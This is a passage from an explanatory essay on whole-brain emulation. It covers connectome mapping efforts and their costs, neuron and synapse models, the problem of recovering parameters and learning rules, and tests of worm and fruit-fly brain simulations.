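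Barcoding a whole human brain would be harder still. Even with 25 tags instead of 18, Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that about 10 million neurons would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to, though the position of each piece would help tell some of these apart. The person would also have to receive the viruses while alive, so barcodes can't help with a brain already preserved without them.

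### The maps so far

The first complete connectome, published in 1986, covered the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers at the MRC LMB in Cambridge combined images from several worms and traced every branch by hand. There are now about ten worm connectomes. The MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that researchers mapped the 3,000 neurons of a fruit fly larva in 2023 and the brain of an adult female fly, with about 140,000 neurons, in 2024.

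*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, *Cell*, September 2026) maps the whole central nervous system of a male fly, with the brain still attached to the nerve cord. The map has about 166,700 neurons and 125 million connections, making it the largest complete connectome by number of neurons. According to MRC LMB, it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, or about half an hour per neuron. Fly maps are already good enough for researchers to run simple models on them.

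The brain of the larval zebrafish, which is tiny and transparent, will probably be mapped next. Januszewski and Jain say a fully proofread map is coming, and their team has released an early version of a dataset that combines one larva's brain wiring with recordings of its brain activity.

Nobody has mapped a whole mammalian brain. In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was "no use asking for the impossible", meaning the wiring and activity of a cubic millimetre of brain. Zimmer (2025) quotes this in an article about MICrONS, a consortium that had just mapped both in that volume of mouse brain. Researchers at the Allen Institute cut the cubic millimetre into more than 25,000 slices. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and the data take up 1.6 petabytes. Proofreaders have finished only about 2% of the neurons.

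The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* (2025) called this the largest wiring diagram of a mammalian brain ever built, and it still appears to be. A Harvard team has funding to image ten cubic millimetres, which NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024) describes as a fiftieth of a mouse brain. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain still listed part of the mouse brain among future maps.

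The largest human sample, also about a cubic millimetre, is a slab of cortex 170 micrometres thick that surgeons removed while operating on someone with epilepsy. Software found about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses in it, but proofreaders had finished only 104 cells when the map first came out. Zanichelli and colleagues give the sample's share of a human brain as 0.00007% in one place and 0.000001% in another. The sample is 1.05 cubic millimetres and a human brain is about 1.2 million, so the right figure is about 0.00009%. The higher figure is roughly correct and would fit a fairly large brain. The lower one is nearly ninety times too small, perhaps because someone added a percent sign to the fraction, about 0.000001, without multiplying it by 100.

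### From a mouse to a human

Estimates of the time and money needed to map a whole mouse brain have fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping one would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for proofreading. Schons, who found the idea of brain emulation absurd when the Wellcome report came out, now sees a path to mapping a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, and credits expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER for the difference.

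Most of the saving has to come from proofreading. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by PATHFINDER's factor of 84 leaves about $80–250 million, which alone could use up Schons's whole budget. Imaging has to get much cheaper too, since Wellcome's estimate for it was two or three times that budget. Barcodes may not reduce the cost much further, because they solve the same problem as PATHFINDER in a different way. Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons puts the first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions" and later ones in the tens of millions, assuming that proofreading becomes almost automatic. The higher estimate looks safer, since nobody has used any of these methods on more than a small part of a mouse brain.

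At 10 nanometres a voxel, a mouse brain contains about 5 × 10^17 voxels. An electron microscope recording 200 million voxels a second would need about 80 years to scan it, and twenty microscopes would need about four. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so scanning one would take about 190,000 microscope-years. To finish in ten years, a project would need 19,000 microscopes running day and night. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a separate estimate of 30,000 microscopes, and say that an advanced electron microscope can cost $1,000 to $5,000 an hour to run. Even at the lower price, the human scan would cost about $1.7 trillion.

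With LICONN as it stands, the job would take even longer, about 900,000 microscope-years. But LICONN's inventors used a standard microscope not designed for speed. Light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a thin layer of tissue at a time, already record voxels about 56 times faster, though not yet in enough detail to trace every neuron. If a microscope combined that speed with LICONN's resolution, scanning a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years. Microscopes of this kind cost roughly $200,000 each, so buying enough to finish in a year would cost a little over $3 billion. That doesn't include preparing the tissue, and every extra round of staining means imaging the whole brain again, so three rounds would take 48,000 microscope-years.

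Storage is a smaller problem than the raw size of a brain scan suggests. At 10 nanometres a voxel, scanning a human brain would produce between one and three zettabytes, depending on the number of bytes per voxel. The world's total digital storage in 2025 was about 16 zettabytes. Researchers have already compressed electron microscope images by a factor of 128 without making them harder to trace, which would reduce a human brain scan to around 20 exabytes, or 20 million terabytes. Storing that much data is expensive, but large technology companies already do so on a similar scale.

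Proofreading is a much bigger obstacle. Experts spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron they corrected in the human sample. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for 150 million people. Proofreading 84 times faster would still take nearly two million people a year. The real figure could be higher, because the sample was a slab only 170 micrometres thick, and most long axons leave it before anyone has to follow them very far. It could also be lower, because about 80% of human neurons are in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain, so most neurons are small. Either way, scanning a human brain would require software that hardly ever needs a person's help.

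Schons expects software to reach that point soon, and estimates that a first human connectome would then cost around a hundred billion dollars at current equipment prices, with later ones in the tens of billions. These figures are the mouse estimate multiplied by a thousand, so they give some idea of the scale but are too rough to use for a budget.

### What a scan can miss

Researchers can lose part of a brain while cutting it. Park and colleagues note that the MICrONS team had to divide its sample into separate volumes and reconstruct each on its own because sections were missing. That sample was only one cubic millimetre. A human brain is too big to slice thinly in one go, so workers would first have to cut it into slabs, perhaps a millimetre thick, and later match up the severed axons on either side of every cut. Zanichelli and colleagues say such cuts are harder to make cleanly in bigger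 brains.

A project to copy one person has only one brain to work with, so it can't start again if it ruins that brain, as a laboratory working with mice can. Builders of a species-generic emulation could fill gaps in the scan with typical wiring from other brains. An individual emulation would lack whatever memories or habits depended on the missing connections, and the builders might not know which ones they were.

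The scan might also leave out a molecule that nobody thought to record. Researchers have labelled about 20 proteins in one piece of expanded tissue, but Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron's activity might need hundreds of different molecular labels. The direct electrical links between cells are also easy to miss in electron images because they are only about 2 nanometres wide. LICONN can reveal some of them by labelling a protein they contain.

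The method determines whether anyone could correct such an omission. Researchers who collect their sections on tape or silicon wafers can restain some of them years later, but those who shave layers off a block destroy each layer after photographing it. Expanded tissue can be stained several times, but no later stain can recover a molecule that the preparation destroyed or washed away. A cautious project would scan many mice before it scanned a person, and keep as much of the tissue as possible.

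Even a scan with no gaps and every useful label would be a static record that does not show neurons firing or synapses changing.

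## Recovering how neurons behave and change

Turning a wiring diagram into a working model requires an equation for how each neuron responds to input and another for how each synapse passes signals on. These equations contain parameters, numbers such as how quickly a neuron recovers after firing. Even one digital neuron with a few synapses has at least hundreds of parameters, according to Schons, and a detailed one can have millions.

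There is still no great model of the worm *C. elegans*, which Schons attributes to researchers lacking the data to set the parameters correctly. Computing power isn't what limits models of small animals, since a chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has.

### Equations for a neuron

One of the simplest models of a firing neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. It treats the neuron as a single point whose voltage rises with input and leaks away without it:

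τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R I(t)

Here u is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, and du/dt is how fast it changes over time, t. Without incoming current, the voltage settles at u_rest. I(t) is the incoming current, and R is the membrane's resistance, which determines how much a given current can change the voltage. The time constant τ determines how quickly the voltage changes. When u reaches a threshold, θ, the neuron fires and the model resets u to a lower value.

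Suppose a neuron rests at −70 millivolts, fires at −50 and resets to −70. Its resistance is 100 megohms and its time constant is 20 milliseconds. A steady current of 0.3 nanoamps adds R × I = 30 millivolts, so the voltage climbs towards −40, following u(t) = −70 + 30(1 − e^(−t/20)) with t in milliseconds. It reaches the threshold after 20 × ln 3, or about 22 milliseconds, so the neuron fires about 45 times a second. A current of 0.19 nanoamps would raise the voltage only towards −51, so the neuron would not fire.

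With a threshold 5 millivolts higher and the same 0.3 nanoamps of current, the neuron takes 36 milliseconds to fire and produces only 28 spikes a second. Nobody can read the threshold from an electron microscope image, so two modellers could start from the same perfect connectome and build simulated brains that behave quite differently.

In a network, the current into a neuron is the sum of what arrives through its synapses: I(t) = Σ w_j s_j(t), where w_j is the strength of the synapse from neuron j and s_j(t) is the brief rise and fall in current after neuron j fires. A connectome shows which of these synapses exist, but the modeller has to get their strengths and the time courses of their currents from other sources.

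The Hodgkin–Huxley model, based on experiments on the squid's giant axon, replaces the simpler model's fixed threshold with the ion channels that produce it. The voltage opens and closes sodium and potassium channels, and the charge flowing through them changes the voltage. Both firing and the shape of each spike follow from the equations. With more types of channel, the model can also produce bursts and other patterns that the simpler model leaves out, but each type adds parameters to measure.

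Compartment models divide a neuron into connected segments, each with its own voltage and often its own ion channels. Several inputs that arrive together on one dendrite can set off a local spike there, while the same inputs scattered across the cell might do very little. A model that treats the neuron as a single point can't represent this difference. Some models use thousands of compartments per neuron, although Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five may often be enough.

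### Forward dynamics and update rules

All these equations describe what a neuron does over milliseconds to seconds, with the wiring and synaptic strengths held fixed. Researchers call this the brain's forward dynamics. The update rules describe how the strengths, the wiring and the neurons themselves change over minutes to years. A copy with accurate forward dynamics but wrong update rules could probably finish a sentence but might not remember it the next week.

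| Process | Timescale | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Response to input | Milliseconds | The neuron's voltage and firing |
| Short-term plasticity | Milliseconds to seconds | A synapse becomes weaker or stronger with use, then recovers |
| Long-term strengthening and weakening | Minutes to hours to develop; lasts for hours, days or longer | The lasting strength of a synapse |
| Structural change | Days to weeks | Synapses form and disappear |

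Short-term plasticity belongs with the forward dynamics because it wears off. In the common Tsodyks-Markram model, each spike uses up part of a synapse's limited supply of resources. If each spike uses half the remaining supply and three arrive before any of it recovers, the second has half the effect of the first and the third has a quarter. Other synapses grow stronger with repeated use. Zanichelli and colleagues say simple models like this fit the experimental data well.

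Long-term changes are harder to model. Many models use spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires just after. The simplest version wrongly predicts how synapses change during bursts of spikes and at different firing rates, so modellers have added rules that depend on several spikes at once or on the amount of calcium entering the cell. These rules reproduce the results of experiments that stimulate neurons in particular ways, but nobody knows whether they also hold for the irregular activity of a brain in everyday life.

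Learning rules that contain only spike times also leave out much of what affects learning. Sleep, stress, hormones and drugs all change what people remember, partly by changing which genes a neuron uses and which proteins it makes. Neurons also form new synapses, so a modeller needs to know where these will grow as well as how strong they will be.

Most brain models avoid all this by freezing the synapses. A frozen copy of a person would start with that person's memories and skills, provided the scan captured them. It could probably recognise a friend, answer a question and hold a phone number in mind for a few seconds, since ongoing firing and short-term plasticity can support such brief memory, but it would then forget the conversation. It could write itself notes, but it could never get better at anything, whereas even people with severe amnesia can often learn a new motor skill. Its behaviour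 might also deteriorate within minutes, because it would lack the constant adjustments that living neurons make to stop their activity from running out of control or dying away.

The minimum standard in the report that Schons led doesn't require plasticity, so a frozen copy could still meet it. Schons nevertheless argues that any viable emulation must include plasticity.

Copies with slightly wrong update rules are harder to judge. Some people lose a large amount of brain tissue and can still think and speak, so the forward dynamics seem fairly robust, but small chemical changes can alter learning and personality. Benzodiazepines impair memory formation, some antidepressants change how people process emotion, and a variant of a single enzyme, COMT, measurably affects how people think. This suggests that a copy with imperfect update rules would be coherent but would drift away from the original.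 The evidence is ambiguous because benzodiazepines and COMT also affect the signals currently passing between neurons. Still, it shows that a copy with every synapse in the right place could have the wrong temperament.

### What the wiring leaves open

The best-known evidence that structure doesn't determine function comes from a small cluster of neurons in the lobster's stomach. These neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which groups of cells fire in bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, built a simplified model of this circuit with three neurons and seven synapses. They ran every combination of five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths of each synapse, for a total of 5^6 × 6^4, or 20,250,000, model circuits.

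About 20% of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, comparing 15 features of each rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 real lobsters. Of all the circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) passed on all 15 features. These had very little else in common. They included all 150 possible combinations of neurons, and two circuits could produce nearly the same rhythm even though the conductances compared differed by at least a factor of three. Only one synapse's strength mattered much. It was weak in 99.9% of the successful circuits, as it is in real animals.

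A model can match recordings of a brain's activity perfectly and still have the wrong parameters, which makes it hard to work out the parameters from the activity. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives a general reason for this, which is that a circuit has far more parameters than its output has features, so many different circuits must produce the same output.

The same experiment shows that wiring and synaptic strengths are not enough to predict activity. When Prinz and colleagues kept all the synapses the same but swapped in different neurons, some circuits produced the normal rhythm, while others fired irregularly or had cells that never fired. A 2025 follow-up, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, tested 100 different models of the circuit and reached the conclusion in its title. This complicates emulation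 because a connectome mostly records the synapses, and this circuit is more sensitive to changes in the neurons' own channels.

A builder may not need the exact settings if millions of combinations work, but the values have to suit one another. In the lobster model, 98% of the combinations failed, even though every neuron and synapse had a plausible value on its own. A builder who filled each gap with a typical value for that kind of cell could easily end up with a set that doesn't work.

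Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models could show that real circuits vary this much. Experiments have since partly answered that question. In *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018), one of the original researchers reports that many important parameters vary two- to sixfold between animals, which is substantial but much less than the hundredfold range the models allowed. Marder also subjected crabs' circuits to changes in temperature, acidity and potassium. All of them coped well with large changes, but extreme ones made the circuits crash in ways that exposed their hidden differences. A copy with the wrong parameters might likewise pass every ordinary test and then behave unlike the original under unusual stress.

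Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin make the problem worse. Prinz and colleagues note that the pyloric circuit can produce many different rhythms with the same wiring, depending on which modulators are present. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* reports that a combination of modulators at moderate concentrations made the rhythms of different crabs more alike. A model without modulators might therefore exaggerate the differences between individual animals. Researchers have fluorescent sensors for only about 12 to 15 of the hundreds of neuromodulators known to act in the brain.

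Experimenters can reduce the uncertainty by stimulating neurons as well as recording them. Injecting current into one cell and seeing how the others respond can reveal connection strengths that don't show up in normal activity. Researchers could in principle do this for every neuron in a worm, but nowhere near every neuron in a person. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. The best attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons, and the largest recordings in mice reach about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain. Most of these recordings are also too slow to detect individual spikes.

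### What structure can predict

Some of the missing numbers are related to structure that is visible under a microscope. In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, Holler, Köstinger and colleagues (2021) kept slices of mouse cortex alive and measured how strongly pairs of connected neurons affected each other. They then used light and electron microscopes to find every contact between the same neurons. A synapse's effect increased linearly with its size.

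For the scan-then-run argument, this is one of the most encouraging results in neuroscience, because it means a scan can provide at least an estimate of w_j. But the result covers only one kind of connection in one region of the mouse brain, and w_j is the only number it provides. A synapse's size doesn't indicate how quickly it weakens with repeated use or how it will change when the animal learns. Holler and colleagues also found that each synapse has at least 2.7 sites on average for releasing chemical signals, which makes synapses more complicated than many models assume.

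In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) combined a connectome with machine learning. They built a network with the real wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. They didn't know the neurons' properties or the exact strengths of the synapses, so they set those values by training the network to detect movement. The training used no recordings of neurons, but the network's predictions of how particular neurons respond agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

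This shows that wiring combined with a task greatly narrows the possibilities. But Lappalainen and colleagues already knew what the circuit was for. Nobody could write down the equivalent task for the parts of a human brain used to weigh a moral decision or plan a career.

Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used wiring alone to predict that six types of cell in the fly's visual system help it see shapes by responding to the orientation of lines and edges. Seung left these predictions for experiments to test. They relied on an expert interpreting the diagram, which would be hard to repeat for every circuit in a human brain.

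Therianos's 2026 preprint, *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, tries to separate what the wiring explains from what training adds. It compares a model of a fly larva's brain with scrambled versions that keep the same statistics for the number and strength of connections. The overall size of the response depended mostly on those statistics, but where signals went depended heavily on the exact wiring. When only a few sensory inputs were active, activity stayed within a fifth of the network's core in the model with the real wiring, compared with two thirds in the scrambled versions and the whole core in a random network. These results come only from models, as Therianos did not measure activity in real larvae.

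*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports a simulation of an adult fly's connectome in which nothing was fitted. Signals travelled along a pathway if it supplied at least about 2% of the target's input. The model's failures came from things missing from the wiring diagram, such as an electrical synapse or the background activity of neurons that are always active. The preprint also notes that signals in living worms don't spread as their anatomy predicts.

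These results are fairly consistent, and suggest that exact wiring determines which signals can reach which neurons more than what the neurons do with them. To predict the latter, Zanichelli and colleagues propose using data from small animals to train a model that predicts a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, then applying the model to mammals. This seems sensible for the forward dynamics, but it would be much harder for the update rules, because even in a worm or a fish, researchers would have to observe how each synapse changes over days.

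### Whether memories are in the structure

Emulating a particular person also requires the preserved brain to contain that person's memories. There is good evidence that long-term memories don't depend on continuous electrical activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until electrical activity in the brain stops, and the patients wake up with their memories. Blocking protein production disrupts a memory while it is forming, but experimenters found no effect on recall when they waited six days or more after training to block it.

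It is less clear which structures hold the memories. Most neuroscientists favour synapses, and Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage*, say that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses but that conclusive evidence is still missing. Some of the tiny spines on which synapses sit disappear when neurons get cold and grow back in the same places when they warm up, so something else must record where the spines were.

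For *What are memories made of*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed neuroscientists by email between August and October 2024. They received 33 responses from people who had published on the physical basis of memory (a 12.1% response rate) and 279 from people who had presented at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience (7.3%).

Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. Only 45.6% agreed that someone could in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, even one that included every biomolecule, while 32.1% disagreed. Many of them thought the reader would also need recordings of brain activity or information about the animal's experiences.

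The survey then described a brain preserved under ideal conditions with aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue chemically before cooling it. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that such a brain would contain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, but few answers were near the median, and they clustered around 75% and 10%. The median chance of building an emulation with the original's long-term memories was 40% if the builders had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if they had also recorded the same animal's brain cells while it was alive.

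Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues expected an emulation to require far more information than decoding a few memories, so it is odd that respondents gave both about a 40% chance. One explanation is that an emulation can use a memory without anyone knowing how to decode it. Another is that people answering a 20-minute survey don't have precise probabilities for such questions. The memory specialists were less optimistic about decoding, with a median of 30% against 50% for the conference group, but there were too few specialists to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

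The survey had too few replies to show what neuroscientists in general believe, but it gives little support for treating the matter as settled in either direction. The increase from 40% to 62% suggests that a project copying a particular person should record as much as it can before that person dies, and that a brain preserved without such recordings is a worse starting point.

### Three ways to learn the update rules

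To learn the update rules, researchers need many examples that each record a neuron's type, its state, the inputs it receives, and how it has changed after a given time. But a detailed scan requires dead tissue, so it gives only one picture of each synapse, with no later picture to compare it with.

The most direct alternative is to grow neurons in a dish. Technicians would turn human stem cells into neurons, wait one to three months for them to mature, stimulate them with light or electricity, and fix them after a set time. A microscope would then record which molecules had changed. Each measurement destroys the neuron, so following a change over ten points in time takes at least ten neurons. The materials and microscope time would cost roughly $30 to $100 per measurement at scale, which leads to these rough totals for a programme lasting about a year:

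| Measurements | Microscopes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | $5 million |
| 1 million | 60 | $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | $5–10 billion |

Nobody knows how many measurements are necessary. If there are 1,000 types of neuron, testing each in 10 starting states, with 10 patterns of input, at 10 points in time, would take a million measurements. If the results also depend on neuromodulators and genetic background, testing 10 mixtures of neuromodulators and 10 genetic backgrounds would raise the total to 100 million, and the programme would cost more than the microscopes for a fast scan of a human brain. Good experimenters wouldn't test every combination, but they can skip some only if the factors combine in a simple way, and they would need experiments to find out whether that is true.

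Researchers might have to learn the rules for how neurons behave and change only once. Most of what distinguishes one person from another is probably in the wiring, so later projects could reuse most of the rules, with some adjustment for genes. A bigger worry is that young neurons in a dish have no body, no sleep and no normal neighbouring cells, so rules learned from them might be wrong for a brain.

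Researchers could instead simulate the molecules inside a synapse and derive the rules from chemistry. A simulation records every molecule at every moment, so one run might replace 10 to 100 laboratory measurements. But one recent simulation of about 1,000 molecules from a single signalling pathway inside one spine took about 2,400 processor-hours to cover ten seconds of biological time. Learning takes minutes to hours and involves many more pathways, so a useful run might cost $20,000 to $2 million, even after programmers had adapted the software to graphics chips. A million runs would cost at least $20 billion.

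Simulating individual atoms would be slower still. Zanichelli and colleagues say that such simulations usually cover billionths of a second or less, and at best a few millionths, while an ion channel can take thousandths of a second or longer to open. For now, growing neurons is clearly more practical. That could change if someone finds a way to simulate groups of molecules together without losing accuracy, because better algorithms can reduce the computation a simulation needs, while neurons would still take more than a day to mature.

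The remaining approach is to let machine learning find the rules. Modellers would write a flexible rule, run the model, compare its activity with recordings from real brains, and adjust the rule's parameters to reduce the error. This already works for single neurons, and newer simulators can calculate how each parameter contributes to the error. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* applies a related method to a 31-parameter model of the crab's version of the pyloric circuit. The method maps the whole range of settings that agree with the data, rather than one good fit, and so shows what the data can't determine.

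Fitting is probably the approach that needs the fewest resources and most easily gives wrong results. It would require recording the same neurons for long enough to see them learn, but recordings that cover a whole human brain average over thousands or millions of neurons. Many different synaptic rules could produce the same averages. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that even modeling forward dynamics in the worm with few built-in assumptions would need almost ten times as many recordings as exist. A rule that fits the data may not be the one the person's brain uses, which weakens the case that the copy would keep that person's values.

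A project would probably combine all three, using cultured neurons for most cell types, simulations for a few important reactions, and fitting to adjust the result. It would then have to run the model for a long time to check it, because an error in the update rules might take months of simulated life to appear, while an error in the forward dynamics can appear within seconds.

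## Testing the copy on worms and flies

Nobody has an emulated human to test, so the evidence on whether copying a brain works comes from small animals. Researchers have built running models from the connectomes of the worm and the fruit fly. These models are hard to judge because a virtual animal can look convincing even if nothing inside it works as it does in the real animal.

### What counts as passing

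The field has no standard tests for a brain emulation, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, an essay by a researcher who works on worm models, suggests a demanding one. A simulated worm on a simulated plate of agar should behave like a real worm on a real plate. It should react in the same way to a poke or a flash of light, and it should keep acting like a worm instead of becoming less and less accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues also rate emulations on how long they can learn for and how much of a personality they reproduce. Together these suggest five tests:

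| Test | What researchers compare | How a bad copy could pass |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings | The model's activity with recordings that its builders didn't use to fit it | It has picked up the usual patterns of activity but not what causes them |
| Interventions | What happens in the model and in the animal when someone silences or excites the same neurons | Its builders tried only a few well-understood neurons |
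| Behaviour in a body | How a simulated body and a real one move and react | The software that moves the body does most of the work |
| Learning | How the model and the animal change after the same experience | The test ended before the errors had time to grow |
| Individual likeness | Whether the model resembles its own original more than other members of the species | The comparison covers only a few obvious traits |

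Interventions are probably the most informative tests. A neural network trained on recordings can predict what a brain will do next without containing anything like the brain's synapses. But it is much less likely to predict the effect of switching off a particular neuron unless its parts correspond to the animal's.

Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models of several species on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all ten. Testing whether a model matches a particular individual is hard even in animals, because researchers very rarely record an animal's brain activity and then map the same animal's wiring.

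### Running the wrong wiring

The most important control is to run the same model with the wrong wiring. If a virtual fly walks just as well with its connections shuffled, its walking is no evidence that the scan captured anything useful. Researchers can shuffle the connection strengths, rewire the network while keeping each neuron's number of partners the same, or use a different animal's connectome.

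The choice of control can change the result. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, studied the fly vision network that Lappalainen and colleagues built. The real wiring at first seemed to have an advantage over random wiring, but most of that advantage disappeared once both networks started from random settings and each neuron in the random network had as many partners as in the real one. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) reports a result that depended on how the scrambled network treated the connections at the boundary between sensing and movement.

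Modellers also often tune the settings that a connectome leaves open until the real wiring works, then reuse them for the scrambled version. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, shows that this can be misleading. A mirror image of the fly's visual wiring should work about as well as the original, and it did with settings Liu constructed for it. But with settings tuned for the original, the mirror image did worse than a scrambled network in all 50 versions of the model.

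Liu also modelled the mushroom body, the part of a fly's brain that learns which smells go with reward or punishment. In a memory test, one set of its real connections scored nine percentage points higher than a scrambled set, even when Liu tuned each network separately. When Liu allowed only settings that agreed with measurements from living flies, the real connections scored nine points lower. With one setting at the value that brain imaging suggests, the model with the real wiring couldn't learn at all, which must be a fault in the model because flies can learn.

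Some of the fly's wiring outperformed scrambled wiring in every version of the comparison. Keeping the dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate improved learning however Liu tuned the networks, and the fly's internal compass needed its real layout to remember a direction. So the wiring does matter, but outperforming a scrambled network once is weak evidence unless the comparison was fair to both networks.

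### Forty years with the worm's wiring

Scientists have been trying to simulate the worm *C. elegans* since the 1990s. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University described a virtual worm that reacted to pokes on the head and did little else. The team didn't know the electrical properties of the worm's neurons, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right reaction.

The best-known attempt, OpenWorm, grew out of a New Year's resolution that an engineer posted on Twitter in 2010. At about the same time, David Dalrymple (davidad, of the later uploading plan) started a project at MIT to stimulate living worms' neurons with light and record the effects. Dalrymple wrote in 2011 that it would be extremely surprising if the problem were still open in 2020, but abandoned the project in 2012. In 2025, Asterisk's essay still described the problem as open.

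The OpenWorm project joins c302, a model of a worm's neurons, to Sibernetic, a model of its body in fluid or gel (Sarma and colleagues, *OpenWorm*, 2018). Researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels directly, so the project estimated the others from similar channels in other animals. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so it can't sense the results of its own movements. It also doesn't follow smells, seek a comfortable temperature or learn. *DD002*, an OpenWorm design document from February 2026, defines success as movement within 15% of measurements from real worms, so a model could meet that standard and still fail at nearly everything else a worm does.

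BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's team released in December 2024, adds the missing feedback. The concentration of food around the virtual worm affects its neurons, the neurons drive 96 muscles, and the resulting movement changes how much food the worm senses. The worm moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes the network as the entire 302-neuron system, but Zanichelli and colleagues say that it models 136 neurons and has not yet been expanded to the rest.

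Ma's team had to fit much of this model. They checked five simulated neurons against electrical recordings and set the properties of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms, without strictly requiring each synapse to have the effect its neurotransmitter would suggest. The match was close, but because the team had tuned the model to get it, it is weaker evidence than predicting new recordings would be. Removing the model's synapses or the branches of its neurons disrupted forward movement. This shows that the movement depends on the network, but damage on that scale would probably stop an incorrect model from moving too.

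The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons. One large dataset contains about 1,000 minutes from some 60 freely moving worms, with roughly 150 neurons in the head recorded less than twice a second. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe a 2024 project in which Simeon and others trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds, but because they didn't model the synapses, they were simulations, not emulations. For the fastest-improving type of network, doubling the training data reduced the error by a factor of about 1.57. If that trend continued, predicting nine times as far ahead, or roughly two minutes, would take about 30 times as much data, from some 8,400 worms. Thirty times the data is nearly five doublings, and 1.57^4.9 is about nine.

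Critics of emulation argue that if scientists still can't make a faithful copy of the worm, forty years after mapping its 302 neurons, a map of the human brain's 86 billion neurons seems unlikely to let them copy a person.

The usual reply is that the main thing missing was data on how neurons behave, not the map. Asterisk's essay explains that for decades researchers could measure neurons' electrical properties only by attaching electrodes by hand, to about three neurons at a time. Bright, sensitive indicators of neural activity became available only between 2013 and 2015. According to The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, the worm datasets are still too small for a whole-worm model, and the wiring, gene activity and recordings come from different animals.

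The worm is also hard to copy. Most of its neurons seem to use smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes. It has more than 300 neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act outside synapses. Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40% to 50% of their synaptic connections. The worm's soft body also bends so much that individual neurons are hard to follow under a microscope.

The worm projects could hardly have succeeded without the right measurements. Researchers can breed worms by the thousand and stimulate almost any neuron they like, yet they still don't have enough data, and they will have far less from any one human brain. The worm's history is strong evidence that a wiring diagram alone isn't nearly enough for emulation, though it doesn't show that emulation is impossible.

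### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The most successful test of a connectome so far comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Their model of the fruit fly's brain is very simple:

1. It takes its wiring from the FlyWire connectome of a female fly, with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses.
2. It makes each neuron either excite or inhibit the neurons it connects to, according to software that predicts which neurotransmitter the neuron releases.
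3. It uses the leaky integrate-and-fire equation for every neuron, with the same values throughout. Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45.
4. It sets the strength of a connection by multiplying the number of synapses by 0.275 millivolts. This is the only number that Shiu and colleagues were free to adjust.
5. No neuron fires until the researchers stimulate some of them, usually sensory neurons, and see which others respond.

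One synapse has very little effect. With the model's time constants, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses at once to make a resting neuron fire. About 50 synapses would be enough if the sending neuron kept firing 100 times a second.

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. Exciting the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9, a motor neuron that helps lift the proboscis, in every run. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths, the same stimulation activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 runs. This is good evidence that the wiring matters for this reflex, although the control has the weakness Liu describes, because the shuffled networks used a setting chosen for the unshuffled one.

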